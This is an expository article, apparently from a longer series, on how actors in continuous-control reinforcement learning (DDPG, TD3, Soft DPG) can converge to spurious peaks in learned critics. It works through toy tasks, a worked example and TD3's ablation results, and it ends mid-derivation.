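# Spurious maxima and sharp peaks in learned critics over continuous actions

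## How an actor follows a learned critic, and what a spurious peak is

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. At every time step the program receives a state $s$, a description of its situation, and outputs an action $a$. The environment responds with a number, the reward $r$, and the next state $s'$. For a simulated robot, the state might be the joint angles and velocities, and the action might be one torque per motor. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the aim of training is to find a policy with a high return. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, once for every step it lies in the future.

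With only a few possible actions, a program can estimate the value of each one and choose the highest. It can't do this for torques and steering angles, which are continuous and so have infinitely many possible values. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, where three settings per joint already make 2,187 actions and fine control needs many more settings. The paper's algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), is an actor-critic method, which uses two neural networks. The critic takes a state and an action and outputs $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows. The actor takes a state and outputs an action. Training adjusts the actor's weights, the numbers inside the network, to increase the critic's value for that action.

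The actor's update uses the critic rather than the reward. If the critic overestimates the value of some action, the actor can settle on that action and perform badly, much as a search over pixels can find an image that fools a classifier.

### The critic and its bootstrapped target

The critic approximates the true action value, $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$: the average return that the program would actually obtain by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the actor $\mu$ from then on. This number is not available during training, so DDPG builds a substitute. It stores every transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, a large store of past experience, and draws random batches from it. For each transition in the batch it computes a target

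$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$$

and changes the critic's weights to shrink the squared difference $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$. The primes on $Q'$ and $\mu'$ mark slowly moving copies of the two networks, which keep the target from shifting at every update. Without the copies, Lillicrap and colleagues found, learning was very poor in many environments.

The target combines one observed reward with the critic's own estimate, at the next state, of the rewards that follow. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the critic learn from single steps instead of whole episodes. It also spreads errors, because a value that is too high at $s'$ raises the target for every state that leads to $s'$. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, unrolled the recursion and showed that the critic estimates the discounted sum of future rewards minus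 the discounted sum of the residual errors at each step, so small errors per update can add up to a large one.

The target can also be biased because it uses the actor's action, and the actor moved to that action because the critic's value there was high. Fujimoto and colleagues showed this with a short proof that compares a small actor step along the critic's gradient with an equally small step along the gradient of the true value. The actor that follows the critic scores at least as well on the critic, and the actor that follows the true value does at least as well in reality. So if the critic does not underestimate the second actor's value on average, it must overestimate the first actor's value on average or get it exactly right. The bias from one step may be tiny, but the next target includes it.

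### The deterministic policy gradient

Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, supplied the rule by which the actor learns. Write $\mu_\theta(s)$ for the actor's output with weights $\theta$, and $J$ for the expected return. Under some smoothness conditions,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^{\mu}(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right].$$

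This is the chain rule, averaged over the states the policy visits. The factor $\nabla_a Q^{\mu}$ is the action gradient, which is how much the value changes per unit change in each component of the action, measured at the actor's current output. The factor $\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta$ is how much that output changes per unit change in each weight. Suppose the actor outputs a torque of 0.30 in some state, and the slope of the value there is −0.60, so more torque means less return. If a weight raises the torque by 2 units per unit of weight, the product is −1.2, and the update lowers that weight.

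The theorem is about the true action value. In practice, a learned critic replaces it, and the actor uses only the critic's slope at one action per state, not its height there or anywhere else. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes the procedure as following the critic's gradient uphill to a local maximum.

Silver and colleagues warned that an approximate critic need not give the true gradient, and that its gradient need not even point in a direction that increases the real return. They worked out conditions under which substituting the critic's gradient is harmless, which require its action gradient to match the true one with the least mean-squared error. Unbiased samples of the true gradient are hard to obtain, so their algorithms fitted values instead. They argued that, for smooth function approximators, a reasonable fit of the values will give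 approximately the right gradients. This is a reasonable assumption for the linear critics they mostly used, but much less safe for a large neural network, which can bend sharply between data points.

### What the critic's loss leaves open

The loss is an average over stored transitions. In a continuous state space the same state almost never comes up twice, so the buffer usually holds only one action for each stored state. The rest of the action landscape (the critic's value as a function of the action, with the state held fixed) comes from generalization, which depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and what it has fitted at similar states. Two critics that agree on every stored pair and every target have the same loss, even if they differ at other actions.

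More data helps less than one might hope. If 20 actions fall at random on the interval from −1 to 1, there is about a 12% chance that none falls in a given stretch of length 0.2. With six action dimensions, a box of side 0.2 takes up one millionth of the action space. Real buffers are less evenly spread, because DDPG explores by adding noise to the actor's output, so the actions cluster around the actor's recent outputs.

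Slopes are even less constrained than values. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, note that the usual training objective pushes the critic toward accurate values without constraining whether its action gradient is correct or smooth. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, put the same complaint into a bound. If $L$ limits how fast the actor's output changes with its weights, then

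$$\|\nabla_\theta J - \hat\nabla_\theta J\| \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left\|\nabla_a\big(Q^{\mu}(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big)\right\|,$$

with the slopes taken at the actor's action and $\hat\nabla_\theta J$ standing for the gradient computed from the learned critic. The error in value does not appear. A critic that is too high by 100 at every action contributes nothing to the right-hand side, while one that is nearly right everywhere but wrinkled can contribute a great deal.

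Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier (2025), in *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning*, measured errors in the value and in its action gradient separately on a one-dimensional task whose correct values they could write down. A neural critic trained on values alone had a mean-squared error of 0.045 in the value and 0.43 in the gradient. Training on slopes as well cut the value error roughly fourfold, to about 0.013, and the gradient error twentyfold, to 0.021. The resulting policy's error fell twelvefold. On a simulated four-legged robot, the same change made early learning faster and smoother but did not consistently raise returns. The method also needs a differentiable simulator, which most applications lack.

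The loss permits spurious peaks, but whether training produces them, and how often, is an empirical question. Neural networks often interpolate smoothly, and Lillicrap and colleagues observed that DDPG still learned good policies on harder tasks where its value estimates were visibly worse.

### Four shapes that are easy to confuse

A spurious peak is a maximum of the action landscape where the critic overestimates the true action value so much that moving there lowers the real return. These peaks can be wide or narrow, and the width matters in practice. A narrow spurious peak is a sharp rise over a small range of actions, with no matching rise in the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues warned that deterministic policies can overfit to such "narrow peaks in the value estimate". Averaging the critic over neighbouring actions flattens them.

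That averaging barely changes a broad spurious rise or plateau, where the critic's estimates are too high over a whole region, typically one with no data. An actor can travel a long way up a gentle but false slope there. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling the start-up of industrial processes, describes this danger in learning from fixed datasets, where the actor comes to exploit regions beyond the data in which extrapolation has made the critic's estimates too high.

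Some tasks have narrow real peaks, so a sharp peak in a critic does not prove that the critic is wrong. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) mentions inserting a peg into a hole, where only a small region of actions has a high value. A critic that showed a smooth hill there would be wrong. A bound on the critic's slope that is tight enough to exclude a narrow spurious peak will also distort a real one of the same height and width.

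The remaining shape is a real local maximum that is lower than the best one. If some middle range of torques is unsafe, the good actions fall into separate groups, and the true value has a local maximum in each. An actor that stops at a lower maximum gets a poor return even if the critic is perfectly accurate. Jain and colleagues measure this failure as the gap between the critic's highest value in a state and its value at the actor's action. They also explain why the actor can get stuck even though neural network training tends to get around bad optima. Training searches through millions of weights, but the search here is through the action space, where the task's reward determines the shape of the value function and extra network capacity cannot smooth it out.

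A narrow spurious peak and a narrow real one can look identical in a plot of the critic, so telling them apart also requires the true action value over the same range of actions. In a simulator, one can estimate this value by resetting to the same state before each action, taking the action, following the policy to the end of the episode, and averaging the returns over enough repetitions to make the noise small. The actions also need to be closely spaced, because a sweep in steps of 0.25 can miss a peak that is 0.1 wide.

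Most published checks are coarser. Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critic's average value over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the buffer. DDPG's critic clearly overestimated the return, but a constant offset, a broad rise and a narrow peak at the actor's chosen action would all produce the same gap.

*Zero Collapse* (2026) comes closer to what the question requires. Its task involves bids, with a threshold at 5, and the analysis varies the bid in one fixed state with two decisions remaining. Below the threshold, the reference values are about 10. They jump to about 15 just above it and then decline. The values implied by the learned critic drop sharply at the threshold instead. This critic estimates the values of states, from which the analysis derives values for actions, and its error is a step in the wrong direction rather than an isolated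 peak. The error is visible only when the two curves are compared.

### A worked example

Take a single state, an action between −1 and 1, and a true value of $1 - a^2$. The best action is 0, and it is worth 1. Let the critic be exact except for one bump of height 0.8 and width (standard deviation) 0.05, centred on 0.6:

$$Q(a) = 1 - a^2 + 0.8\,\exp\left(-\frac{(a-0.6)^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right).$$

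| Action | True value | Critic | True slope | Critic's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.92 | −0.03 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.18 | −1.10 | +8.60 |
| 0.596 | 0.64 | 1.44 | −1.19 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.62 | −1.40 | −5.73 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

This critic is decent by the usual measure. Its mean-squared error over uniformly distributed actions is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8^2 \times 0.05\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.028$, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.17. But the greedy action, the one with the highest critic value, has moved from 0 to about 0.596. The critic's value there is about 1.44 and the true value is about 0.64, so the error at the maximum is almost five times the root-mean-square error.

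An actor climbs this landscape in small steps. The critic's slope is zero at the true optimum, at the false peak on top of the bump, and at the bottom of a shallow valley near 0.46. An actor that starts left of the valley reaches the true optimum, while one that starts right of it ends on the false peak, even if it starts far to the right, where the critic is exact. For example, an actor that starts at 1.0 moves left toward the true optimum but stops at the false peak, which lies in between. Although the critic is wrong by more than 0.1 on only about 10% of the interval, 27% of starting points lead to the false peak.

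The starting point also affects what an observer would see. If the actor starts at 0.47, the critic's value rises from 0.81 to 1.44 while the real return falls from 0.78 to 0.64. If it starts at 1.0, the real return rises from 0 to 0.64 and then levels off, which looks like ordinary successful training.

A critic's average error is a poor guide to its error at the maximum. A critic that is too high by 0.17 at every action has the same root-mean-square error as the one with the bump, yet it leads the actor to the right action from every start. If the bump is made a tenth as wide, the root-mean-square error drops to 0.05, but the false maximum is as high as before and 21% of the starts still lead to it. The error in the critic's slope is a better warning sign. With the original bump, the root-mean-square error of the slope is about 2.4, twice the typical size of the true slope.

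Better optimization does not help here, because a search over the whole interval would always pick 0.596, where the critic is highest. An actor that starts at 0.2 stops at 0, which is the best action even though the critic's value there is 0.44 below its maximum. With a real local maximum, by contrast, a wider search improves the return.

The example assumes small steps. If each step equals 0.1 times the slope, an actor that starts at 1.0 moves to 0.80 and then to 0.64, where the steep side of the bump produces a large step to −0.40. It then settles at 0. Coarse updates can jump over a narrow spurious peak in this way, but they can jump over a narrow real peak just as easily, and they don't let the actor escape a broad rise this way.

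The example also freezes the critic. In ordinary training, the program would try the action 0.596, receive a return near 0.64 and store the result. The critic's estimate for that action is 0.8 too high, so further updates should lower the bump. The harm it does before then depends on how quickly the correction comes. In the meantime, bootstrapping passes the error backward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for a state one step earlier is too high by 0.79, and the excess ten steps back can still be 0.72.

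## Small tasks in which the whole critic can be plotted

The false bump in the worked example was added by hand. Training a critic on a task with one action dimension, then plotting it alongside the true action value, shows what training itself produces. The whole action range fits on one axis, so the plot shows any peaks that lie between the sampled actions.

### A reward in one narrow interval

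Na and Lee built a task with one state, in which the action is a number between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, so the critic still has to bootstrap even though the state never changes.

The next state is the same whatever the program does, so the present action affects only the present reward. The true action value is therefore $r(a)$ plus a constant. It is higher by 1 inside an interval of actions than outside it, and its slope is zero everywhere except at the interval's two edges, where the value jumps.

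After training, the DDPG critic's value rises and falls irregularly across the action range, which makes its action gradient noisy. The true value is flat except at the edges of the box, so every slope elsewhere is an error. Some of these errors would be useful, since a ramp leading up to the box gives a distant actor a direction that the true value lacks. A local peak outside the box is harmful, because an actor that climbs it stops at an action that earns nothing. Na and Lee present the plot as an illustration, without a count over repeated runs, so it shows that DDPG can produce such a landscape but not how often it does.

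Even with a perfect critic, an actor at 0 would have an action gradient of exactly zero and would never move.

### Averaging over nearby actions

Na and Lee propose a remedy for both problems, the soft deterministic policy gradient (Soft DPG), which rests on Gaussian smoothing. Smoothing replaces the value of a function at $a$ with its average over random actions near $a$:

$$f_\sigma(a) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[f(a+\sigma w)\right], \qquad \nabla f_\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[f(a+\sigma w)\,w\right],$$

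where $w$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The second formula needs only values of $f$, so it works even where $f$ jumps. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the setting in the paper's experiments. The box then becomes a hill of height 0.20, and at action 0 the hill has a slope of about 0.11, where the box had none. The effect doesn't reach far, though. At −0.5 the slope is about 0.00002. Smoothing also shrinks true and false bumps of the same size equally.

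Some earlier methods smoothed the critic after learning it. Soft DPG puts the noise into the equation that defines the critic's target:

$$Q_\sigma(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',w}\left[Q_\sigma(s', \mu(s')+\sigma w)\right].$$

(TD3 adds similar noise to its targets.) This $Q_\sigma$ is the true action value for a policy that adds Gaussian noise to every later action. The first action, $a$, has no noise, so in the toy task $Q_\sigma$ is again $r(a)$ plus a constant, a box with vertical edges. The definition of $Q_\sigma$ therefore can't explain why the trained Soft DPG critic looks much more orderly than DDPG's and follows the rewarded interval better. The averaged targets, or the different actions that the new actor tries, are more likely causes.

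The slope that helps a distant actor comes from the actor's update:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{s,\tilde a}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\,\big(\tilde a-\mu_\theta(s)\big)\,Q_\sigma(s,\tilde a)\right], \qquad \tilde a = \mu_\theta(s)+\sigma w.$$

In practice the algorithm, Soft DDPG, draws 50 random displacements from the actor's output, evaluates the critic at each resulting action, and moves the output toward the actions with high values. It never differentiates the critic with respect to the action. A narrow wrinkle in the critic changes the values of only a few of the 50 samples, so it has little effect on where the output moves.

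Estimating the slope from random displacements makes it noisy. A constant offset in the critic doesn't affect DDPG's actor, but with 50 random displacements an offset of 100 leaves a typical error of $100/(0.2\sqrt{50}) \approx 71$ in the estimated slope for a state. Subtracting the average value first would remove most of this error, but the update doesn't do this.

Na and Lee compared soft DDPG with DDPG on seven simulated control tasks, with five runs each, using both the standard dense rewards and stepped rewards. In the stepped version of Ant, a four-legged robot receives 50 points at each of six distances, for a maximum of 300. Soft DDPG averaged 272 and DDPG 191. On Walker2d, which gives 2 points per 0.2 units of forward progress, soft DDPG averaged 80 and DDPG 13. Soft DDPG had the higher average on six of the seven stepped tasks, although its lead on HalfCheetah (1,698 against 1,599)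 is well within the spread between runs. On the seventh, Humanoid, it averaged 144 against DDPG's 580.

With dense rewards, DDPG had a higher average than Soft DDPG on five of the seven tasks, including Humanoid, where it scored 2,496 against Soft DDPG's 438. On LunarLander, one of four additional tasks, DDPG scored 273 and Soft DDPG −788. Soft DDPG won clearly on dense Ant, but the authors also used Ant to choose $\sigma$ and the number of samples. The authors expected some loss on dense rewards, since smoothing biases a landscape that is already smooth. The noise from large values may be another cause.

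The gains on stepped rewards are consistent with the idea that steps degrade the critic's action gradient. They don't show whether DDPG's actors were stuck at spurious local maxima in the critic or in a low region that really is flat, because smoothing helps in both cases.

### A deadlock on a line

Both kinds of trap appear in *The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019), which examines why DDPG can fail on seemingly trivial tasks with sparse rewards. In the experiment, a program starts at position 0 on a line and can move by up to 0.1 in either direction per step. Moving below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Any first step to the left therefore solves the task, but DDPG succeeded in only 94% of runs.

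Better exploration did not eliminate the failures. DDPG's usual exploration noise drifts gradually from step to step and restarts at zero in each episode, so the first actions hardly vary. Matheron and colleagues replaced it with a rule that picks a completely random action 10% of the time, which gives each episode at least a 5% chance of success on its first step, whatever the actor does. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 training steps. In every failed run, the actor output +0.1, the largest step to the right, in every state. The training batches after an episode still contained about six rewarded transitions on average.

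The deadlock begins before the program finds any reward. Both networks start with outputs near zero, but the critic's early updates create small slopes because changing its value at one action also changes it at others. The actor climbs these slopes. Matheron and colleagues isolated this drift in a version of the task with no reward. In all ten runs, the actor quickly reached one of its two limits, +0.1 or −0.1, and stayed there.

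If the actor outputs +0.1 in every state, the critic's target for an unrewarded step is $\gamma Q(s', 0.1)$. The correct value of this term is zero, because an actor that always moves right never receives a reward. The critic converges to 1 for actions that reach the reward immediately and 0 for all others. These are the true action values for this actor, so the critic's loss is zero.

The critic's slope at +0.1 is zero, so the actor, which follows that slope, then doesn't move, and the critic's targets don't change either. Matheron and colleagues proved that, for an idealized critic that can represent the jump exactly, neither update changes anything, whatever transitions the batch contains. They also checked this with real networks by letting the optimal policy collect all the data after step 20,000, and the stuck runs did not recover.

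Runs that found the reward earlier were more likely to succeed. The program found the reward within its first 50 steps in 63% of runs, and all of those runs succeeded. Of the other runs, 96% succeeded, but the rate was 87% among those that had found no reward in the first 1,600 steps.

This alone would make DDPG fail far more often than it does, because the actor drifts to the right in about half of all runs. In this task, most of these actors recover because the critic is inexact. A neural network can't represent a jump, so it usually fits a ramp instead, and if the ramp extends as far as +0.1, the actor can follow the slope back to the reward.

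The error has a different shape in the failed runs. When Matheron and colleagues stretched the vertical axis, they found many unwanted local extrema over the unrewarded actions, where the critic looks flat on an ordinary scale. At the starting position, the critic had a strong local maximum at the action +0.1, and a valley separated this maximum from the rewarded actions.

These ripples are false maxima, but they barely meet the definition of a spurious peak. All the actions around them earn a return of zero, so an actor that climbs one loses no return, but it gets stuck there. The critic's highest values are still correctly placed among the negative actions, so a wider search should find them. Matheron and colleagues tested this by sampling 100 actions and training the actor to output the one with the highest critic value. The success rate quickly reached 100%. The same search would fail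 in the worked example above, where the false bump was the highest point.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor outputs a distribution over actions, also solved the task immediately. Matheron and colleagues inferred from TD3's update rules that it can deadlock in the same way as DDPG.

The 1% failure rate was measured on one tiny task with a 2019 version of DDPG, and it is weak evidence about other settings. The mechanism has more support. Seven years later, Na and Lee found the same kind of irregular critic in a task with a stepped reward, and their stepped benchmarks show the problem in simulated robots too. Jain and colleagues also study actors stuck below the critic's maximum, and they use several actors to search the landscape.

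### Two rewarded regions

A task with two real peaks of different heights gives a cleaner test of local search. Metz, Ibarz and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL*, used one with a single step and two action dimensions. A large region of actions has a moderately high reward, and a smaller region has the highest. Because there is only one step, the critic fits observed rewards without bootstrapping.

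When the data covered the action space evenly, DDPG's critic reproduced the reward surface accurately. Its actor still converged to the lower peak, a failure caused by local search alone.

The paper's alternative, SDQN, divides each action dimension into bins and chooses one dimension at a time. For each partial choice, a network estimates the best value that the remaining dimensions can still reach. With two dimensions of 32 bins each, this takes 64 estimates instead of 1,024. SDQN found the higher peak, but its returns varied a lot at first. Metz and colleagues traced much of this to actions whose values the critic overestimated. Training went faster when the program sampled actions near its current choice, because it then tried the overestimated actions more often and corrected their values, which lowered the false maxima.

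*Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the work later called Greedy Actor-Critic, compared more methods on a task with one state and actions from −2 to 2. The reward has two peaks, one of height 1.0 at action −1 and one of height 1.5 at action +1. Each method had 20 runs with its best settings. The paper plots every run but gives a numerical result for only one method.

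| Method | Shape of the critic | Where the runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Expert | Unrestricted | Almost always the better peak |
| Actor-Expert with DDPG's usual noise | Unrestricted | The better peak in most runs |
| Actor-Expert with PICNN's critic | One hill | Almost as poor as PICNN |
| PICNN | One hill | About 10 near each peak |
| NAF | Quadratic | Many runs settled on neither peak |
| QT-Opt and wire-fitting | Two hills possible | Quite often the worse peak |
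| DDPG | Unrestricted | Trouble similar to that of the other methods |

NAF (normalized advantage functions) and PICNN (partially input convex neural networks) restrict the critic to a single hill so that its maximum is easy to find, but a single hill can't fit a reward with two bumps. When NAF explored widely and found both bumps, it fitted one broad parabola over them, with its top between them at action 0, where the reward is about zero. This broad peak is spurious, and more data would not remove it because the critic's restricted shape makes it unavoidable.

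QT-Opt and wire-fitting can represent both bumps and search the critic widely, so Lim and colleagues suspected that the problem was exploration. With their settings, DDPG's usual noise has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.4. Once an actor has settled at −1, the noise would have to reach about five standard deviations to take it to the centre of the other bump. Without data from there, the critic can underestimate the better peak, and even a perfect search would then choose the worse one.

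To separate the causes, Lim and colleagues changed one part of Actor-Expert at a time. Actor-Expert samples 30 actions from its actor, keeps the six with the highest critic values, and makes the actor more likely to output those. Some runs failed when it used DDPG's noise, but using PICNN's critic hurt it far more. In this task, a critic with the wrong shape mattered more than weak exploration. DDPG's failures are harder to attribute to one cause because its data and its search are both local. Lim and colleagues suggest that the single action its actor outputs can swing back and forth between the peaks during learning.

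### From one action dimension to many

These comparisons depend on plotting the whole critic, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of action dimensions grows. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 over the range from −1 to 1 has 201 points in one dimension, but about 66 trillion in the six action dimensions of HalfCheetah, for a single state. Wide search has the same problem. In one dimension, 100 random samples will almost certainly hit an interval of length 0.2, but in six dimensions their chance of hitting a box with sides of that length is about 1 in 10,000. Matheron and colleagues did find that their sampling method beat DDPG on sparse-reward versions of HalfCheetah and a reaching task, but cautioned that overestimation and other failures might also have affected those results.

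The usual substitute for a full plot is a slice, which varies one or two action dimensions and holds the others fixed. A slice misses any peak that lies off it, and it can show a peak where the full function has none. For example, $-x^2 - y^2 + 3xy$ has a maximum at the origin along both the $x$ and $y$ axes but rises along the diagonal $x = y$, so an actor that looks trapped in both slices can still escape along the diagonal.

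Metz and colleagues plotted slices of this kind for Hopper, a one-legged robot with three action dimensions, varying two and setting the third to zero. The critics looked very noisy, with block-shaped artifacts that probably came from feeding the network a binned copy of the action, but the noise did not seem to hurt the final policy. They point out that only the regions with the highest values influence the chosen action, so a critic can be rough elsewhere without affecting that choice.

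Failures in small tasks may not carry over to larger ones. PICNN was unstable on the two-bump task, but Lim and colleagues did not see the same instability on HalfCheetah, Hopper or Ant. They suggest that roughly good actions may be enough for locomotion.

One-dimensional tasks also call for caution because they exaggerate the danger of a single narrow peak. On a line, an actor can't get past a false bump without crossing it, which is why even the narrower bump in the worked example stopped 21% of the starts. If the same bump sits on a round hill in two dimensions, most actors pass beside it. By a rough calculation, it would catch fewer than 1% of actors whose starting points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. One-dimensional tasks also don't show how many such peaks there might be in higher dimensions, since each added dimension gives the critic far more untested actions at which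 to be wrong.

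## TD3 and the claim that actors overfit to narrow peaks

Results on small tasks show that training can give a critic false maxima. For simulated robots, whose critics nobody can plot in full, people usually cite a sentence in the 2018 paper that introduced TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Fujimoto and colleagues raised the concern there that deterministic policies can overfit to narrow peaks, and proposed adding noise to the critic's targets. Later descriptions of TD3 often treat the concern as established fact and the noise as its cure, but the evidence for both is indirect.

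### Where the wording comes from

TD3 is DDPG with three changes. It trains two critics and puts the lower of their two estimates in the target, which counteracts overestimation. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates. It also adds noise to the next action in the target, a step that Fujimoto and colleagues call target policy smoothing:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s',\, \mu'(s') + \varepsilon\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.2^2),\, -0.5,\, 0.5\big).$$

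TD3 draws noise separately for each component of the action, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and clips it at 0.5, which affects only about 1.2% of the draws. It draws new noise each time it takes a transition from the buffer, so over many updates the critic fits an average over actions near the actor's output.

Fujimoto and colleagues stated the concern about narrow peaks without citing evidence for it, then turned to a related problem. A target computed at a single action includes the critic's error at that action, so the targets vary a lot. They reasoned that similar actions should have similar values, and that averaging over a small range of nearby actions should make the targets steadier.

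The phrase "incorrect sharp peak" comes from *Twin Delayed DDPG*, a page in Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching guide to deep reinforcement learning. The page describes a failure that can happen in DDPG, where the critic develops such a peak for some actions, and the actor quickly exploits it and then behaves in a brittle or incorrect way. This describes a narrow spurious peak well, but the page has no plot or example of one.

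Some later accounts state the claim less cautiously. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3, lists a tendency to overfit to peaks as one of two failings of earlier actor-critic methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) credits the noise with making the critic fit whole regions of similar actions "rather than sharp peaks". Both passages describe TD3 as background and do not test the claim.

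### What the 2018 experiments measured

In the paper's comparison of critic values with real returns on Hopper and Walker2d, taking the minimum of two critics greatly reduced DDPG's overestimation. This supports using two critics, but the comparison does not test whether smoothing the target with noise removes peaks.

The evidence on smoothing comes from an ablation that removed or added one component at a time. The table shows the average return over the last ten evaluations, across ten runs of a million steps each. "Retuned DDPG" has TD3's network architecture, settings and exploration noise but none of its three changes.

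| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without the minimum of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |

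Without smoothing, TD3's return fell by 28% on Hopper, 12% on Walker2d and 6% on HalfCheetah, and barely changed on Ant. The ablation has no error bars, but the paper's main results give standard deviations for the full algorithm's best scores, including 115 on Hopper and 540 on Walker2d. If the runs without smoothing varied by the same amount, the drop on Hopper would be far too large to be due to chance, and the drop on Walker2d would be a little over twice its standard error.

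When smoothing was the only addition to retuned DDPG, Hopper's return fell from 1,062 to 908, while the other three tasks improved. Fujimoto and colleagues considered most of the gains from single components insignificant. If narrow false peaks were the main problem for DDPG on Hopper, smoothing alone should have helped, but it helped on Hopper only in combination with the other changes.

The TD3 paper contains no plot of an action landscape and no count of peaks, so its ablation is only indirect evidence about them. Smoothing improved TD3 on Hopper, but other explanations fit that result. Removing the delay in the actor's updates reduced performance on Hopper by almost exactly as much as removing the smoothing did, even though the delay doesn't involve averaging over neighbouring actions.

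Another explanation is that the actor learns to avoid states in which a small slip loses a lot of reward. With noise in its targets, the critic estimates the return of a policy that adds noise to every later action, so it gives those states lower values. Fujimoto and colleagues mention this in the paper as an extra benefit in random environments where the program can fail. It could matter for a robot that can fall over, even if its critic had no false peaks. The results in the table fit this explanation, since the losses were largest on Hopper and Walker2d, while the paper describes HalfCheetah and Ant as tasks with episodes of stable length.

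### Averaging the false bump

Averaging can certainly remove a narrow peak. In the earlier worked example, the true value was $1-a^2$ and the critic had a false bump of height 0.8 and width 0.05 at action 0.6. Suppose that one averages this critic over Gaussian noise with TD3's standard deviation of 0.2, ignoring the clipping and the limits on the action. The hill drops by $0.2^2 = 0.04$ everywhere. The bump becomes wider and lower, with a new width of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.206$ and a new height of

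$$0.8 \times \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05^2+0.2^2}} \approx 0.19.$$

Averaging moves the greedy action from 0.596 back to about 0.03, where the true value is 0.999. The averaged landscape has no other maximum, because its slope is negative from there to 1. An actor taking small steps would therefore end near 0.03 from every starting point, whereas 27% of starting points led to the false peak before averaging.

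The result depends on the noise being wide enough. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the bump keeps a height of 0.36, and the false peak is still the highest point, at 1.01 compared with 0.99 for the true optimum. Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 does not remove a broad bump. If the bump had a width of 0.3 instead of 0.05, averaging over this noise would leave it with a height of 0.67 and move the greedy action only from 0.48 to 0.42.

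The averaging gets much stronger with more action dimensions. A bump 0.05 wide in each of six dimensions shrinks by a factor of about 5,000, because the one-dimensional factor applies once per dimension. A real peak of the same shape shrinks just as much, so smoothing can hurt in tasks with such peaks.

### The landscape that TD3 does not average

That calculation averages the landscape the actor is climbing, which TD3 doesn't do. TD3 averages the critic at the next state and uses the result as part of the target for the current state and action. OpenAI's version of the target shows the difference clearly:

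$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\min_{i=1,2} Q'_i(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the noisy next action and $d$ is 1 if the episode ends at this step and 0 otherwise. In a task with a single step, $d$ is always 1, so the target is simply the reward and the noise drops out. The actor's update has no noise either. It follows the first critic's slope at the actor's exact output, much as in DDPG. If the worked example were a one-step task, TD3's smoothing would leave the bump at its full height, and the same starting points would lead to it.

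Smoothing does reduce the error that bootstrapping passes back from later steps. Suppose the worked example describes the critic at $s'$, where the actor outputs 0.596, on top of the false peak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bump adds 0.79 to the target for the previous state without noise, but only about 0.19 with TD3's noise, or about a quarter as much. At $s'$ itself, however, smoothing doesn't lower the bump or move the actor's output.

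TD3's noise affects the critic's shape indirectly. An action's value depends partly on the state it leads to, so false peaks at later states can raise the targets of some actions more than others and create new bumps at earlier states. The noise shrinks these bumps. It reduces much less the bumps that a network forms while interpolating between the actions in its data, since those can appear even when every target is correct. Na and Lee make the related point that their own smoothed targets do not in general yield the Gaussian average of the ordinary action value.

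Ball and Roberts (2021), in *OffCon3*, make a mathematical case that TD3's noise favours a smooth critic. For small noise, in one action dimension,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[Q(s,\mu(s)+\varepsilon)\big] \approx Q(s,\mu(s)) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a^2}\bigg|_{a=\mu(s)}.$$

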